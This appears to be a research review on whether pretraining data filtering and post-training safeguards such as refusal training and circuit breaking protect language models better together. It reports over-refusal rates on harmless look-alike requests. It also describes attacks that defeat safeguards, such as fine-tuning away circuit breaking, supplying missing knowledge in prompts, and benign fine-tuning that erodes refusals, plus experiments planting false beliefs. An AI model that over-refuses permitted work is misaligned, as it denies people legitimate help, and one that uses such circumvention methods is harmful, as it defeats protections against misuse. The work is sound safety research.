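These were preliminary experiments with few test questions and an automated judge that 1a3orn doesn't consider very reliable. The Mistral model was also in the opposite situation from a filtered model. It knew what bread and lawns were and had to learn new values, whereas a filtered model would have ordinary values but lack the facts needed to apply them. Good values might be enough when everyday words make the harm clear, but a model with good values still wouldn't know that a laboratory procedure it has never read about is dangerous.

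The form of the training answers may also matter. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only how the answers turned down the harmful requests. The answers contained a stock refusal sentence, only the reasons for refusing, or both. They also compared reasons that named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") with generic ones ("This kind of behavior is illegal"). They then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless look-alikes. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

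| Training answer to harmful requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Refusal sentence and reasons | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Reasons only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Generic reasons | 3% and 2% | 66% and 60% |
| Reasons that name the act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Models trained on reasons were much better at recognising harmless requests, but slightly less safe. Kim and Kim think stock refusals teach a model to react to surface features of a prompt. Rathi and Radford used one-sentence refusals, so a filtered model may be able to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones better than theirs did.

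Reasons that name the act worked best, but on a filtered subject they would have to explain why a particular procedure is dangerous, which would teach the model new facts. Generic reasons mostly avoid this problem and still did much better than a refusal sentence, so they would be sensible to try on a filtered model. The results might not carry over, though. In one example from Kim and Kim, the model has to distinguish "How do I blow up a house?" from "How do I blow up a balloon?", and its pretraining data covered both houses and balloons. If the questions were about two viruses missing from that data, the model would have much less information to distinguish them.

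## Do filtering and post-training safeguards protect better together than apart?

Refusals, referrals and partial answers all require the model to produce a suitable reply. Circuit breaking is a cruder safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing whenever text from a chosen subject comes up, so that whatever the model writes next is useless. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to models whose pretraining data they had already filtered to remove hazardous biology, to see whether the two defences work better together than alone. The experiment is also a second direct test of whether post-training works on a removed domain, because circuit breaking depends on detecting the subject in the model's activations, and these models had been trained on very little text about it.

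### The filter and the tests

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. A separate final stage used the other 50 billion, half from web pages and the rest mostly from scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of instructions.

A Llama model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats, and the 6,178 terms that were typical of those papers formed the word list. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and removed only 5% of documents.

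The word list caught 98% of the threat-related documents in a labelled test set, but when the test set included ordinary web pages, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were threat-related. It wrongly flagged articles on the economic effects of COVID-19, for example. A far more lenient filter relied on the classifier throughout and removed only about 1% of documents in the main stage and 2% in the final one. It still had over half of the strong filter's effect on both tests below.

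Both tests come from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on what O'Brien and colleagues call "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. To make the test harder to guess, the researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868 for the first test. For the second, a fill-in test, they computed the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on either test.

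### How circuit breaking works

Circuit breaking needs two collections of text, one from the subject to be suppressed and one of ordinary material. Training then pursues two aims at once:

1. On ordinary text, keep the model's activations as they were before the training.
2. On text from the subject, push the activations until they are at right angles to the original ones.

Suppose a passage about viruses produces the activations (3, 4). If training changes them to (4, −3), the dot product of the old and new activations is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The new activations have no component along the old direction, so later layers that relied on that direction no longer receive the signal. O'Brien and colleagues trained for this effect at six of the model's 32 layers. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small sets of additional weights.

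They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for changes to the model's activations that would bring back the unwanted output and trains the model to resist them. The aim is to expose and suppress abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

### Scores without an attack

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a web page that accompanies the released models, gives the scores below. Filtering here means the strong filter. Higher is better only for general ability, which is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

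| Model | Multiple choice | Fill-in | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| Filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| Filter and circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.8% | 24.0% | 56.6% |

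Circuit breaking lowered the filtered model's multiple-choice score from 35.4% to exactly the level of guessing. This is evidence that post-training can still affect a model's performance on a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data.

It is harder to tell whether the combination is better than circuit breaking alone. Adding the filter to plain circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score by 4.5 points, about two standard errors for a test of this length. Adding it to the adversarial version made no noticeable difference, but that version had already brought both scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little room to fall. These tests also can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but temporarily can't use it, a difference that matters a great deal once somebody tampers with the model.

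It is also unclear what circuit breaking removed from the filtered model. That model already did no better than guessing on the fill-in test, so the ten points it still had above chance on multiple choice may have come partly from recognizing plausible options. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models lacked exam practice. Training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of an unfiltered and a filtered model by about two points each, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them. But this result doesn't show how much of the filtered model's remaining score came from knowledge.

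This may not matter much for whether post-training can work on a filtered subject. If circuit breaking stopped the model from using test-taking skills on biology questions but left its other abilities mostly intact, something in the model still distinguished biology from other subjects. The filtered models with circuit breaking also resisted answering when the prompt contained the answer, which is better evidence because lack of knowledge can't explain it. Both results agree with Rathi and Radford's probes, which could still identify medical text in models that had never learned medicine.

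The biology models were an easier case in one respect, though. The filter targeted a fairly narrow part of biology and left in any document with only one listed term, so the models had probably been trained on a good deal of text about neighbouring topics. In a model trained without any biology, circuit breaking might have fewer relevant representations to act on.

### Is the safeguard more costly on a filtered model?

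If a model represents a rare subject in a way that overlaps with other subjects, as Li and colleagues hypothesize for toxicity, scrambling the rare subject should do more damage to the others. The published scores allow a rough check. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed when the researchers added circuit breaking to three models. MMLU is the test of general knowledge mentioned earlier, and HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday situations.

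| Starting model | Safeguard added | Biology, multiple choice | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Circuit breaking | −13.5 | −1.3 | −5.3 |
| Strong filter | Circuit breaking | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.9 |
| Weak filter | Circuit breaking | −8.5 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Unfiltered | With adversarial training | −15.6 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Strong filter | With adversarial training | −7.6 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
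| Weak filter | With adversarial training | −4.0 | −1.3 | +0.1 |

Plain circuit breaking reduced general knowledge more in the filtered models than in the unfiltered one, as expected under the hypothesis. Some of that loss is intended, since four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological. But even if accuracy on those four had dropped from 45% to the level of guessing, the overall score would have fallen by less than 1.5 points.

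But the weakly filtered model lost much less on HellaSwag than the unfiltered one, and with adversarial training the filtered models lost less on both general tests. Each row describes a single trained model, so the differences may come from luck or tuning in individual runs. A developer should probably expect some side effects from circuit breaking, but the results don't consistently show that filtering makes them worse.

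The average for general ability in the earlier table also obscures some loss of ability. The last model has the highest average of the six, but only because its score on predicting the final word of a passage rose from 47% to 53%. Its MMLU score fell from 45% to 42%.

### What happens under attack

The two safeguards had different weaknesses. When an attack put 16 example questions with answers in the prompt, filtering alone gave some protection, but less than circuit breaking. Filtering did better on average against an automatic search for prompt text that would draw out correct answers. When a third attack perturbed the model's activations directly, filtering held up better on the fill-in test, while circuit breaking with adversarial training did better on multiple choice.

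Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to the worked examples and the perturbed activations, with similar results on the other tests. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the combination "may lead to improved coverage across diverse attacks", which seems about right. The clearest gain is that circuit breaking protects against attacks that filtering handles poorly. Adding a filter to circuit breaking helps mainly when an attacker can retrain the model. As described earlier, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but left the filter's effect in place.

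How much two safeguards gain from each other depends on how far their failures overlap. If a share *a* of attacks beats the first and a share *b* beats the second, then

> max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share that beats both ≤ min(a, b)

Suppose that 20% of attacks beat the filter and 30% beat circuit breaking. If the failures are independent, 6% of attacks beat both. If every attack that beats the filter also beats circuit breaking, 20% beat both, and circuit breaking adds nothing. The two safeguards had different weaknesses in this experiment, which suggests that their failures overlap much less than in that worst case.

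Attackers can pick their methods, however, and use several in turn. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and then supply the missing information in the prompt. None of the models withstood this kind of combined attack. When a company keeps the weights private, users normally can't fine-tune the model unless the company offers that as a service, so both safeguards are more likely to stay in place.

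### The cost of showing the model the missing subject

Circuit breaking is awkward to use on a filtered model because the developer has to run text through the model about the subject they kept out of pretraining. Refusal training needs only sample questions, which contain much less information than research papers.

Unlike ordinary training, circuit breaking doesn't reward the model for predicting the text it is exposed to, and in that respect it resembles loss masking. The scores don't suggest that the model learned much. After circuit breaking, the strongly filtered model's fill-in score was 1.7 points higher, which is within the range of chance, and with adversarial training it was slightly lower than before.

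This is less reassuring than it seems, because a scrambled model would do badly on the test even if it had learned some biology. A better check would be to undo the circuit breaking with harmless fine-tuning, then compare the model with a filtered one that never had circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues' hostile fine-tuning is a partial substitute. If the safeguard training had taught the filtered models a lot of biology, they should have learned the rest faster than models with only a filter. Instead, they seemed, if anything, slightly more resistant.

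Collecting and labeling the text also costs money. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000. A developer who filters will already have much of this material, since O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's word list from WMDP's collection of papers. But the developer must also keep it secure. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed, as a precaution.

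### Teaching the model false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to complement filtering with a more aggressive method, giving the model false beliefs. They reasoned that false beliefs might protect a model even better than ignorance, because an attacker would have to correct them first. An earlier experiment at Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents.

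Researchers had Claude rewrite the threat-related papers in two ways. The subtle version changed names, numbers and technical terms so that a layperson would notice nothing wrong. The blatant version replaced the content with jumbled school biology, and one sample passage described the anthrax bacterium as a virus. They then mixed the false papers into the final stage of training for filtered models.

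The false papers slightly slowed the models' progress under hostile fine-tuning, but only on the multiple-choice test. On the other measures, the papers were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them. This is surprising, since training on false statements about anthrax shouldn't improve a model's knowledge of it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit patterns in the tests. A model trained on a lot of biological text may get better at picking the answer that sounds right without having the knowledge to explain it. They also think that rewriting each paper separately introduced many unrelated errors instead of a consistent false account that the model could learn. A more careful attempt could therefore still work.

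A similar idea was largely ineffective on the assistants from *Safety Pretraining*. The researchers trained these models on answers that complied with harmful requests but gave wrong instructions.

If false biology can raise a score, the score partly measures familiarity with the subject's language. Post-training might add to that familiarity by accident. For example, training a filtered model on safety answers full of virological terms could make it better at choosing plausible answers about virology, even if the safety answers contained no useful facts. Nobody has measured this, but a developer could do so with little effort by repeating the fill-in test after each stage of post-training.

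### Scrambling is not refusing

The biology models can't show whether a filtered model would behave well in conversation. EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves and don't follow users' instructions, so O'Brien and colleagues could test which multiple-choice answers they chose but not whether they would decline a request. A model that scores low on such a test might still refuse, give a confident false answer or produce gibberish in conversation.

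Circuit breaking also doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones within the subject. The WMDP-Bio questions are harmless, yet the safeguard counts as successful when the model gets them wrong. A chat model with this safeguard might answer a pupil's question about vaccines with nonsense if the question fell within the suppressed area. For the demands set out at the beginning, this is good evidence that a filtered model can recognise a subject, but little evidence of whether it can decline politely or answer the harmless questions.

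The smaller experiment on the *Safety Pretraining* assistants comes closest to testing conduct. A judge scored whether the models complied with harmful requests and how useful their answers were. Circuit breaking also worked on the filtered assistant. It used pairs of answers to the same request and trained the model away from the harmful answer and towards the harmless one, so it taught a preferred response as well as disrupting a bad one. But that filter had removed many kinds of toxic and harmful text, and the assistant had not lost a body of knowledge as the biology models had.

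The biology models were also weak. The unfiltered one scored 43% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more data. With a stronger model, filtering would have more knowledge to keep out and circuit breaking would have more to suppress, so their relative contributions could differ.

### Has anyone tested other combinations?

Work from 2026 hasn't filled the gap. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers combined filtering with safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the filter covered sexual content and personal data, and they left filters for individual harms to future work. Beam therefore provides little evidence about safety training on a hazardous subject that was filtered out of pretraining.

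*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for models trained on biological sequences. One of its examples is Evo 2, whose training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Post-training has played a smaller part in these models, perhaps partly because a model that outputs genetic code has no obvious way to explain a refusal.

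Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, because what the model gives its users then matters more than what it knows. They still consider filtering safer while post-training safeguards remain so easy to defeat. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar case for combining filtering with classifiers that screen a company's incoming requests, since some attacks will probably get past any classifier. Neither study measured how much protection filtering adds to such a classifier.

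Refusal training and preference training are the more important omissions, because most chat models depend on them. The biology models are public, and the filtered and unfiltered versions had otherwise identical pretraining. Researchers could give both versions the same instruction tuning and refusal training, then compare how often they refuse hazardous requests, how often they refuse harmless biology questions, and how well the refusals withstand an attack. EleutherAI lists post-training these models as potentially valuable future work. Post-training would cost far less than the pretraining, for which O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract worth $476,000.

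## What happens when the missing knowledge comes back?

A pretraining filter affects only what a model learns in pretraining. Later, a user can paste a textbook page into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model on the text its developer left out. The two main filtering studies, on hazardous biology and on medicine, measured how well filtered models could use the missing knowledge once they were given it. They did not measure whether models trained to refuse requests on the subject would still refuse at that point.

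### A page in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested what a filtered model can do with supplied text. They took 1,000 abstracts from their collection of threat-related biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a layperson would find hard without it and trivial with it. The models took the test both from memory ("closed-book") and with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

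Like the unfiltered baseline, the filtered models did well on the open-book version unless they also had circuit breaking. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

If a question becomes trivial once the model has the abstract, it mainly tests reading. A model can answer it by matching the question's wording to a sentence in the abstract, without understanding the biology. Someone trying to do harm would need more help, such as combining several papers, and the test doesn't show whether a filtered model could provide it. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give the model a search tool could use the tool themselves. That argument is fair for a model that repeats what it finds, but it gets weaker as models get better at combining scattered findings.

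Rathi and Radford see one advantage that would remain even then. A capable model that never learned a subject would have to reason about it at length before answering, and much of that reasoning would appear as text. A classifier that screens for misuse would then have more text to check than when a model answers from memory. Neither study tested this advantage, and it would apply only if the company runs the model, since someone with the weights can leave the classifier out.

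### Would the refusals hold?

If refusals on a removed subject depend on unfamiliarity, as Rathi and Radford suggest, they might weaken once the subject is familiar again. This is an inference that their experiments don't test. They asked their health questions without supporting text, and when they trained medicine back into their models, they measured how well the models predicted medical papers, not which questions the models refused. O'Brien and colleagues' biology models follow instructions too poorly to test their refusals.

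The inference is stronger for further training than for a page in the prompt. Further training changes the weights. After enough medical papers, "thrombus" is an ordinary word to the model, and whatever signal of unfamiliarity the refusals relied on should fade. A page in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the word stays unfamiliar, and a page full of such words might even make a refusal more likely. But the page also gives the model an answer it didn't have, which might prevent refusals that depend on having no answer, though perhaps not those that depend on unfamiliar words.

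To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask the token-removal model the same health questions with no added text, with a relevant medical page, and with an equally long page about bridges. The bridge page would control for length, because the model learned to refuse short questions and might refuse less often when given any long prompt. If refusals dropped only with the medical page, they probably depended on the model having no answer.

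A vaccine company might, in good faith, fine-tune a filtered model on its own virology papers to restore the missing knowledge. If the model's refusals relied on its unfamiliarity with the subject, this training would remove both the ignorance and the refusals, which the developer had thought were two safeguards. Circuit breaking may be less vulnerable when the knowledge comes from the prompt, because a passage about viruses contains more of the material that circuit breaking responds to.

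### Training the subject back in

In the hostile fine-tuning described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the threat-related papers twice. They ran the attack four times per model, updating all the weights in two runs and only a small set of added weights in the other two. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered baseline after 10,000 steps. The same procedure with Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

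The difference makes sense if circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and only blocks access to it. Almost any further training might disturb the block. A filtered model has much less behind the block to uncover, and ordinary Wikipedia articles contain little of what it would need to learn. (Rosati and colleagues' rescaling experiment, described earlier, suggests that the arrangement of the weights also accounts for part of the resistance to hostile fine-tuning.)

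Rathi and Radford found a similar contrast between filtering and unlearning. They applied RMU, a leading unlearning method, to a model that had learned medicine. RMU pushes the model's activations on medical text towards a random direction while holding its activations on other text in place. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model and the filtered ones on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered baseline did. The table shows how many tokens each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed, relative to the unlearned model.

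| Safeguard | Tokens needed to catch up with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many |
| Loss masking | 3 times as many |
| Token removal | 13 times as many |

Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model had by far the highest loss on medical text, three times that of the token-removal model. But its loss fell steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. A high loss before such an attack is evidently a poor predictor of how long a model will take to relearn the subject.

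Document filtering did only slightly better than unlearning here, which is surprising given how well it held up in the biology experiments. Medicine is a much broader subject than threat-related biology, so a document filter probably misses more passing mentions of it. Using loss to measure recovery may also have made the filters look less effective than they were. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, without learning much medicine, so it could match the baseline's loss well before it matched the baseline's knowledge.

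Filtering also works less well when it starts later in pretraining. Rathi and Radford started loss masking at different points in the pretraining of models with up to 521 million parameters. Waiting until 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective, measured by the computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. A model apparently retains what it learns about medicine early on through a long stretch of training on other things, so a developer can't save much effort by filtering only the last stage. A late filter would also leave the model familiar with the subject's vocabulary, so token removal might lose the advantage it showed in refusal training.

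### Protein models with and without viruses

The most careful comparison of relearning comes from protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, much as a chat model learns to predict words. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reported on models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some of them pretrained without viral proteins.

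Further training on the missing viral sequences brought the filtered models level with the unfiltered ones at every size. For the largest, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. The same researchers estimate that one run of O'Brien and colleagues' hostile fine-tuning cost about $50. They assume that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues report, on two processors, covered all four runs. If each run took that long, the cost would be nearer $170. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still trailed the unfiltered ones after the fine-tuning, and both estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing the papers used for it. Even so, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning sounds like a much higher barrier than a cost of $170.

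Larger protein models needed more fine-tuning to recover the missing knowledge, both in total tokens and relative to the number of pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford had found that the relative amount shrinks as models grow, but the two findings may not conflict. Rathi and Radford pretrained their larger models on more text, so the relative amount could fall even as the total rose. The protein models were all pretrained on the same 315 billion tokens.

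The part of the study closest to the question of alignment gave a filtered and an unfiltered model identical post-training. Both had 3 billion parameters. The task was to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers trained the models on laboratory measurements of such effects. They scored each model by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model's order matches the laboratory's exactly and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. One version of the training used measurements from viral and other proteins, and the other left the viral ones out. The table gives the average score on 18 sets of viral measurements kept back for testing. (The unfiltered scores follow from the filtered scores and the reported gaps.)

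| Model | Before post-training | After non-viral measurements only | After mixed measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.257 | 0.305 | 0.299 |
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Gap | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.063 |

Post-training worked on the removed domain. With mixed measurements, the filtered model gained more than twice as much as the unfiltered one but still finished 0.063 behind. The gap is probably real, since its 95% interval runs from 0.033 to 0.097, but a separate test that corrects for multiple comparisons gives a p-value of 0.12, which does not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

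The researchers took a third model, which had also started out filtered, trained it on the missing viral sequences, and then put it through the same post-training. It finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered model. Learning about viruses late seems to have prepared the model for this post-training as well as learning about them from the start.

Training without any viral measurements (the middle column) closed only about a fifth of the gap between the two models. It raised the filtered model's viral score by 0.073, or 63% of the original gap, which appears to contradict the Wikipedia result. But it also raised the unfiltered model's score by 0.048, so most of the filtered model's gain probably came from learning how to rank mutations in general.

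These models can't refuse anything, so the experiment tests only whether post-training can improve skill in a removed domain. The researchers also pretrained just one model of each kind, so differences between pretraining runs could have affected the gaps.

### Safe pictures and unsafe output

Harmless fine-tuning had a less reassuring effect on image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of pictures that differed in size and in how many were unsafe (violent, sexual, hateful or otherwise harmful). They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe pictures, and used automatic classifiers to judge the results.

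Filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data reduced how often a model produced them, but most of the problem remained. A model trained on the original collection, in which 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe, produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, the rate was 26.4%. A model trained on about 8 million pictures, none of which the main classifier had flagged, still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. A stricter filter, which dropped every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, only lowered the rate to 13.6%.

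Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on a small collection of attractive photographs, all of which the four classifiers had judged safe. Every model produced more unsafe output afterward. Among the models trained on about 8 million pictures, unsafe output rose most in the one with the cleanest training data, by 8.7 points to 25.3%, and by 4.4 to 6.0 points in the others. That model was still the safest, but the gap between it and the model with the most contaminated data shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

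They repeated the test on a filtered model with a second safeguard, a prompt-reading component that other researchers had trained to suppress unsafe meanings. Its unsafe output started much lower, at 9.6%, but rose by a similar amount, 9.4 percentage points, so the extra safeguard kept some of its benefit but did not slow the increase.

### Is knowledge more durable than behaviour?

O'Brien and colleagues' suggested distinction between knowledge and propensities might explain these results. Missing facts would stay missing until someone taught them, while good behaviour would wear off under almost any training. The results from *Safety Pretraining* fit this explanation, since a few harmless mathematics problems were enough to make trained refusals much less reliable.

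The image study is weaker support for this than it seems. Its models had never been trained to decline anything, so they had no trained restraint to lose. To produce an unsafe picture, a model usually needed a prompt that asked for one and the skill to draw it recognisably. Before the fine-tuning, only about 1% of the pictures from innocent prompts were unsafe, however contaminated the training data had been. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the attractive photographs made the models more capable and realistic, which would raise the count of recognisably unsafe pictures whatever the photographs showed. If so, the study measured an improvement in the models' skill rather than a change in their behaviour.

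The medium probably matters more. An image model can compose a violent scene from people, knives and red liquid, all of which appear in innocent pictures. That would explain why filtering removed so little of the ability, and why training on image generation improved what was left. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins, so a model trained on those can infer part of what it missed. The biology test questions often depend on specific findings, which a model can't infer from encyclopaedia articles about other subjects.

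If this is right, harmless training brings a subject back only as far as the model can rebuild it from the knowledge it kept. Three studies that differ in nearly every respect can't establish this, but it is easy to test. Marosi and Antal's model, which never saw the programming language Rust, could already write some of it. Fine-tuning that model on other programming languages should improve its Rust, while fine-tuning a filtered biology model on Wikipedia should still have no effect.

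The studies also used different kinds of training material. The photographs gave the image models practice at drawing, and the laboratory measurements gave the protein models practice at ranking mutations, but the Wikipedia articles gave the biology models no practice at answering exam questions. This difference probably explains less than the medium does, because when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model exam practice, its biology score barely rose.

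For language models, the evidence that trained behaviour is less durable than ignorance comes mainly from refusals that weakened after harmless fine-tuning, and much less from the image study. This difference would be a problem for a developer who relies on both filtering and trained refusals. If a customer fine-tuned a filtered medical chatbot on its own sales records, for example, the model would probably still know as little about medicine but refuse fewer medical questions. A user with a fever and a stiff neck might then get an invented explanation instead of a refusal.

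The image study also shows that a filter's measured lasting benefit depends on which model the filtered one is compared with. After fine-tuning, the cleanest model kept 70% of its lead over the most contaminated one, but the researchers had deliberately added copies of unsafe pictures to the contaminated model's training data. Before fine-tuning, the cleanest model led the model trained on the original collection by about 4 points. Fine-tuning raised the original-collection model's unsafe output by no more than 6.0 points, so the cleanest model's lead over it shrank to at most about 1.3 points, roughly a third of what filtering had achieved.

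## How do developers combine the two in practice?

AI companies publish little about what they leave out of pretraining. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI calls them "incredibly secretive" and blames competition and worries about copyright. But filtering itself seems to be common. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) names OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers of leading models that do it. Since these companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, the combination is probably already in wide use. It is much harder to find out how well those refusals work on the filtered subject.

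### gpt-oss and Beam

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. According to the model card, as quoted by Fortune, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". As mentioned earlier, the company Reflection filtered out sexual content and personal data for Beam, a much larger open model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* adds that Reflection excluded hacking material, such as malware source code, from "training data", but doesn't specify the stage of training.

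Beam's safety post-training began with example answers that a model drafted from a written policy and a judge screened. OpenAI's safe-completion training began in much the same way. Beam's examples included harmless requests that looked harmful. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Beam's safety version for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones.

Reflection tested Beam and gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, on the same conversations about 15 kinds of harm. People wrote the conversations, and in about half of them the writer tried to get round the model's safeguards. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused or redirected.

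| Subject | Beam's filter | Beam | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content | Yes | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| Offensive hacking | Operational material, stage unclear | 88.9% | 81.2% |
| Biological weapons | No specific filter | 83.3% | 78.1% |

These measurements cover behaviour on a filtered subject after post-training, in models far larger than any in the research described so far. They show that a model pretrained on filtered data can still learn to refuse most harmful requests on the subject, but not whether filtering helped or hindered this learning, because neither model has an unfiltered version with the same post-training.

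The order of the subjects probably has more to do with how easy each kind of request is to recognise than with the filters. Beam did best on sexual content, the one subject in the table that Reflection clearly filtered from pretraining. But gpt-oss-120b shows the same order, although OpenAI's filter concentrated on biology, where both models did worst.

Both models also still knew a lot about the subjects that were filtered. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models that Reflection compared, including gpt-oss-120b, scored at least 48.3%, and a score of 31% is better than the median expert's. Beam, whose filters removed much of the hacking material, still solved 9 of 14 easy hacking challenges and about half of the medium ones. So neither model repeats Rathi and Radford's experiment at a larger scale, because in that experiment the medical knowledge was missing.

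A separate test of biology requests better measures whether the models can distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, while ten of the other eleven models refused at most 35.9%. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, and gpt-oss-120b answered at least 97.7%. OpenAI's biology filter evidently didn't prevent this. But gpt-oss-120b still had a great deal of biology knowledge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a more effective filter.

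Reflection also found that Beam refused or redirected only slightly fewer harmful requests when it had a web search tool. This is mildly encouraging for filtered models that can look things up, although the rate covers all 15 subjects and Beam already knew something about many of them. Increasing the safety version from 100 to 501 billion parameters, with the same training data, cut over-refusals by 48.7% but slightly worsened its score on harmful requests. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model had 1.8 billion parameters, so a larger one might not have refused so many unrelated requests.

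### Did Anthropic change its mind?

Anthropic's filtering study of August 2025 did not cover refusals. Chen and colleagues tested what their models knew about weapons, science, code and other subjects, but not how an assistant built from them would respond to a dangerous request. They summarise the effect of their filter as a 33% reduction in harmful capability, measured relative to guessing:

> (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

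The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's knowledge, as measured by how far each scored above chance on this test.

In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, the best classifier was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they had a small classifier flag documents first and used Claude as a second check. Models trained on the resulting corpus had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. One likely reason is that the preliminary tests used documents written by language models, which may differ considerably from real web pages.

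In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering pretraining data about chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. Removing only directly relevant text had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought it would probably work only if it removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at doing their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen conversations, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

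This sounded like a retreat from the August study, and other researchers argued about what had changed. A researcher who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* asked how careful Anthropic's filters had been, whether the tests resembled textbooks or real tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked what had replaced the removed documents. In his team's work, replacing them with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Another critic pointed out that several of Wei's claims were predictions rather than results. A third claimed that Anthropic had already filtered the data for Claude Opus 4 to try to keep the model below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but that the model hadn't ended up clearly below it.

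The two accounts are closer than they seem. A narrow filter that leaves two thirds of the measured knowledge in place fits Wei's description of a fairly small effect. Chen and colleagues counted the reduction as a success because it barely reduced the model's other abilities. Wei applied a far more demanding standard, which was whether filtering could make a model unhelpful to someone building a weapon. His claims about broader filtering are new but difficult to assess because he gave no figures.

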